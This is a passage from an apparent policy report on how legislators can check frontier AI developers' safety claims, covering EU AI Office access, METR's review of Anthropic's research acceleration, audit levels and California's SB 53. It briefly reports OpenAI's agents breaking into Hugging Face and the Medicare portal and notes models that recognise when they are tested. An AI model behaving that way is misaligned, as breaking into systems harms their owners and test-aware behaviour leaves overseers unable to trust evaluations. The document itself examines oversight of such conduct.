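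Getting access to models took longer than getting documents. In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not done the same with Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission's spokesperson said it would ensure that it received access "if needed" once its powers began. On 10 September, Euronews reported that the EU had got access, in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The new powers may have helped, but so may the end of the American restrictions.

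Britain's AISI, which has no legal right of access, published its tests of Mythos within six days of the model's announcement. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that AISI had a "proven track record" while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". Technical skill and a developer's trust may bring earlier access than a legal right to it, though the AI Office did not yet have that right when AISI published.

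### What MEPs get to see

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who helps to apply the Act, to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. It gives MEPs no special right to see what developers submit.

| Information | What the AI Office gets | What MEPs can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a new model | Signatories' model reports | Any summary that the developer publishes |
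| Serious incidents | The developer's report | What the developer or the Commission makes public |
| Replies to formal requests | The replies, with fines for omissions | Whatever the Commission chooses to disclose |
| The model itself | Access for an evaluation | The version that any customer can use |

The Commission can show confidential documents to MEPs under agreed conditions, but it may remove the parts they most want. In January 2021 it let them see a contract with the vaccine maker CureVac in a reading room, with passages blacked out. In 2024 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had not given the public wide enough access to its COVID-19 vaccine contracts, and the Commission appealed.

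MEPs have more power over the Commission than over a developer. The EU treaties oblige the Commission to answer their questions, and the Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. But the Commission can also answer vaguely. Virkkunen may have had good reason not to name the companies she was questioning, since publicity can harm a company that has done nothing wrong. Even so, MEPs could learn more from Euronews than from her public statements.

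The AI Office is much better placed than a parliamentary committee to check a safety claim. Its staff can read confidential test results, bring in experts and spend months on one model. A developer can also tell the Office about an unfixed security flaw without revealing it to attackers.

MEPs cannot easily tell whether the AI Office questions companies well. The Office might accept a poor reply because it lacks the staff to challenge it. The Commission also wants access to American models to protect European hospitals and banks, which could make it reluctant to fine the companies that supply those models. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but confidentiality would make it hard to detect.

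MEPs could reduce this problem by asking the Commission how many model reports arrived late, how many serious incidents developers reported, and how many replies the AI Office rejected as incomplete. These totals would not reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. The Act requires the Commission to report to the Parliament on whether the AI Office has enough powers, but not until August 2028.

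## What a legislator would need in order to check a safety claim

Most of what the AI Office learns is confidential, so MEPs can't see it. Even a legislator who could read all of it would need to know which document settles which question. For example, developers often claim that a new model is "below our danger threshold". They mean that the model is not good enough at something harmful, such as hacking or designing weapons, to need stronger safeguards. That claim depends on at least six separate facts, and a developer can be wrong about one of them even if it is right about the others.

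### The parts of the claim

| Part | Question for the developer | What would test the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which version did you test, and which do customers and staff use now? | A dated list of versions, including unreleased ones |
| Threshold | Who set it, and when did it last change? | Every earlier version of the policy, with the reasons for each change |
| Tests | What result would have counted as dangerous? | A test plan written before the tests, and all the scores |
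| Effort | How hard did testers try to draw out the ability? | Logs of the attempts, or access for outsiders to make their own |
| Safeguards | Which were on during the tests, and which are on today? | Configuration records and a log of failures |
| Contrary results | Who saw evidence that pointed the other way? | Drafts, written objections and private interviews with staff |

The version matters because a company's strongest model is often not the one it sells. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5 and that its staff were using the stronger one, "Model 2", heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). A legislator would have learned little about Model 2 from a true statement about Mythos 5. A committee can ask when most employees got access to each model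 to find out how long the company used it before the public heard of it.

Developers set their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on two thresholds that the company had updated since its previous risk report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have a good reason for a change, such as an old definition that nobody could measure. But a company that both sets a threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it could change the threshold to avoid crossing it. A legislator who has both versions can ask whether the model would have crossed the old one.

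Some tests are too easy to support a safety claim. In June, the evaluator METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, so the tasks could not show the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and limited information from Anthropic. A legislator should therefore ask whether any of the tests could have shown that the model was over the threshold. Test results are also weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if it recognizes when it is being tested.

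The effort that testers put in can change the result completely. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. If testers try once, they will probably see a failure. The chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If a model has a 5% chance of completing a harmful task on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in fifty independent attempts is about 92%, and a patient attacker can easily make fifty. Better tools or extra training may also raise the 5%. A model that refuses a task during a test may still be able to do it, so testers need a version without the usual refusals. A company's statement that "our testers could not get it to do this" therefore means little unless the company also says how many attempts the testers made, what tools they used and which version they tested.

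Safeguards can fail without anyone at the company knowing. A blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. During those months an executive could have told a committee in good faith that the safeguard was working. Monthly figures for how much traffic each safeguard screened might have exposed the gap, as might repeated attempts by outsiders to get past the classifier.

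Contrary evidence is the hardest thing for a legislator to get, because the company decides who sees it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on an internal survey of how its models were used. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the company had not published. The conclusion may still have been right, but a legislator who had read only the company's report would not have known how weakly it was supported.

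### How fast Anthropic's research was speeding up

The section on automated research is the best test so far of what an outside review can add to a company's answer. If AI speeds up AI research, each model can help build the next one sooner, which leaves less time to find out whether the new one is safe. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace at which the company's models improve, if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to continue upward. The doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it.

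Anthropic's public report of August acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR said that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

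The public sentence matched the central estimate, but it would have been equally true of a factor of 1.1. A senator who read it would not have known that the company considered itself close to the threshold and possibly over it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that they had not.

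METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

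Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, which they called a subjective guess.

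A reported speedup depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on such an index and now gain 19, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the old scores were too low at the end of the earlier period and the true gain was 13 points a year, the current pace is only about 1.5 times the old one. If the true gain was 9, the current pace is 2.1 times the old one, and the company is over the threshold. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models, and that one possible explanation was that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. A legislator who asks for a growth rate should also ask which period the company is comparing it with and who chose that period.

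The public cannot check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that could help its rivals move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

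### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it was also describing the threshold to investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, warned that the company might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, Anthropic added that this had occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had seen its current models do.

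The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's whole research program. At a hearing on 10 November, an executive who was asked whether the newest model was below the threshold could truthfully have answered "we think so" without mentioning that the company had met it.

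The filing is not an independent check, and its cover says that no regulator has judged its accuracy. Companies also tend to err on the side of warning investors, because investors can sue over an omitted risk but rarely have grounds to sue over an overstated one. A company may be more tempted to play down a danger in a risk report, which regulators and critics read. A legislator can compare the two documents and ask the company to explain any differences.

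Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether METR's review, the lawyers or new data made the filing clearer. The change came within five days of METR's publication, which fits the theory that companies answer better when outsiders know the facts. But Anthropic had written "may imminently meet" before METR published, and it was collecting new data throughout. It had also seen METR's text in advance, because it had to decide what to redact.

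| Question | From Anthropic alone | From METR's review | From neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much faster was progress by July? | Less than twice as fast | Close to twice, and possibly more | Most of the underlying data |
| How much of the speed-up came from AI? | AI was a key factor in the faster trend continuing | By October, perhaps 80% | The evidence for ruling out some other causes |
| Had Anthropic met the threshold? | Yes, on 10 November, because of what it expected | Plausibly, by July | An agreed date |
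| What did Anthropic expect to happen next? | Enough acceleration to meet the threshold | Nothing, because of redactions | Which models, how much acceleration and when |

Careful outsiders could infer some of this from public information. Anthropic had published that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, and in July Kwa (2026) concluded from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with him, and more output per researcher is not the same as faster improvement in the models. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that their best internal model made them about twelve times faster, while METR estimated a factor of about two for the models. On 6 November Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's redacted assessment with Anthropic's policy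 and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version. Anthropic announced its own determination four days later, but on different grounds.

All three explanations for evasive answers apply to some extent here. Anthropic was partly ignorant, since its own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. Secrecy is a plausible reason for hiding internal metrics and forecasts, which could show rivals what works. It is a much weaker reason for leaving "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2" out of the public version, because a rival could not learn from that sentence how to go faster. Self-interest would explain the omission, but there is no direct evidence of that motive. Anthropic also gave METR the private version and let it publish the discrepancy, which counts against self-interest because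 few companies would have done so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was also pleasantly surprised by how many of its own mistakes the company had disclosed, if "they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

In August a legislator could have got most of the missing information with one question, by asking for the central estimate, its range and the chance that the true figure was above two. In November the more useful question was what Anthropic would do differently. Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications". Its policy for this stage includes recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behavior by people and models, and systematically testing whether models are aligned. A committee could ask which of these measures were running on 10 November, and the company could answer from its records.

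### How independent outside reviews are

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for these reviews, but it needs the company's permission to do them. The terms have varied a lot within a few months. METR (2026) described the terms of its test of Mythos 5.1 in September, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described those of another METR review in October.

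| Review in 2026 | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | It could review and edit the summary |
| Risk report section on misaligned models | The internal version of the report | It could veto publication or redact, but redacted nothing |
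| Acceleration of research | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | It could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the key evidence |

The review in which METR had the best access was also the most heavily redacted. An evaluator who sees only harmless material gives the company nothing to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of independence. It is more useful to know whether the evaluator may disclose that material was redacted and that its conclusions depend on that material, as METR could in November. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from noted exceptions.

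The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades developers on their safety practices, including whether outsiders test their models. In its December 2025 edition, no company scored higher than C+ overall. But the index relies largely on public documents and companies' survey replies, so it is better at finding companies that publish nothing than at checking those that publish a lot. A legislator who wants to know how independent an audit was will learn more from the audit contract, which should show who chose the auditor, who could refuse a request for data and who had final approval of the text.

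### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes making such reviews routine. Independent experts would get secure access to confidential information so they could check developers' safety and security claims. These auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model that is never sold can still do harm and a good test is of little use if managers ignore the result. They would look at how the company uses its models internally, protects them from theft and decides on releases.

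The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
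| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Legislators often worry most that a company is lying, and only the fourth level could rule that out. A first-level audit can still catch an honest mistake or a conclusion that does not follow from the data. It also makes lying riskier, because the company has to deceive specialists who can ask follow-up questions for weeks. METR's access in its work on acceleration seems closer to the second level, but METR examined one subject and could not insist on seeing anything.

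Brundage and colleagues also want audit results to expire. Companies constantly change their models and the software around them, so each audit would list the conditions under which its findings hold and lapse when those conditions no longer apply. METR's finding about July, for example, was weak evidence about Anthropic in November. A developer who cites an audit at a hearing should be able to say whether it is still valid.

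The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Everyone else, including legislatures, might get a summary or a redacted version. A parliament that wants to read the full audits, or to have a trusted official read them on its behalf, would need to write that into law. The Commons committee that named the lack of independent verification as a gap in British law could include such a right in its proposals.

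### Objections to audits

Audits cost money and take up the time of people who could be making models safer. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, to examine one question at Anthropic, whose own staff had to find the data and sit for interviews. A full audit would cost many times more, but that is still little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the money is not a serious objection for a leading developer. The burden would matter more for a startup, which is a reason to limit the strictest audits to the few companies with the most capable models.

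The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss. Anyone who learns how a developer trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival, and spies may find an audit firm easier to break into than the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarize it for them. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. These arrangements reduce the risk without removing it, so an auditor should ask for the least sensitive evidence that is enough to check the claim. An auditor checking a test score, for example, may need the model's answers but not its training method.

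Enron's collapse shows what can go wrong when a company pays its own auditor. In 2000 the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts, and in 2002 Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also recommend publishing financial ties, standardizing contracts and requiring waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A regulator could also choose the auditor and charge the developer a fee.

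An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on developers for access. METR says that developers give it access to their models and tokens to run them. An evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with them. In November METR nonetheless published a finding that its host had understated the acceleration. That is good evidence of its independence in this case, but a legal right of access would make the next evaluator less dependent on a company's goodwill.

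Few people are qualified to do this work, and many of them have worked for a developer or might want to. Waiting periods would shrink the pool further. People who recommend more audits are often in that pool themselves. Several METR employees are among the paper's many contributors, and its lead author works for an institute that promotes audits. The proposal may still be right, but legislators should expect its supporters to underestimate the difficulties. Governments could start with a handful of developers and the claims that matter most, such as whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Automating routine checks and letting auditors subcontract to specialists would also help. If governments demand hundreds of audits before there are enough competent auditors, they will get reports that reassure people but are based on little checking.

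### What US state laws already require

California requires some AI companies to make safety claims but does not require them to hire anyone to check those claims. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks and to what extent, if any, outside evaluators took part. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

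The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This rule would be hard to use against a statement like "not yet by a factor of 2", which was accurate but incomplete, and was more about the speed of research than the danger itself.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. California's narrow definition of such incidents includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and model deception that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, so those break-ins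 may not have met that definition.

California's act also protects employees who warn the attorney general or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a hidden test result might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

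Much of what California collects is not public. The state's public records law does not apply to the incident reports or to large developers' summaries of risks from models they use internally. The emergency office may pass incident reports on to the state legislature, but it must first consider trade secrets and security. Companies can redact the documents they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years. They must also describe what they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. A committee with subpoena power therefore knows that a full version exists and has some idea of what to ask for.
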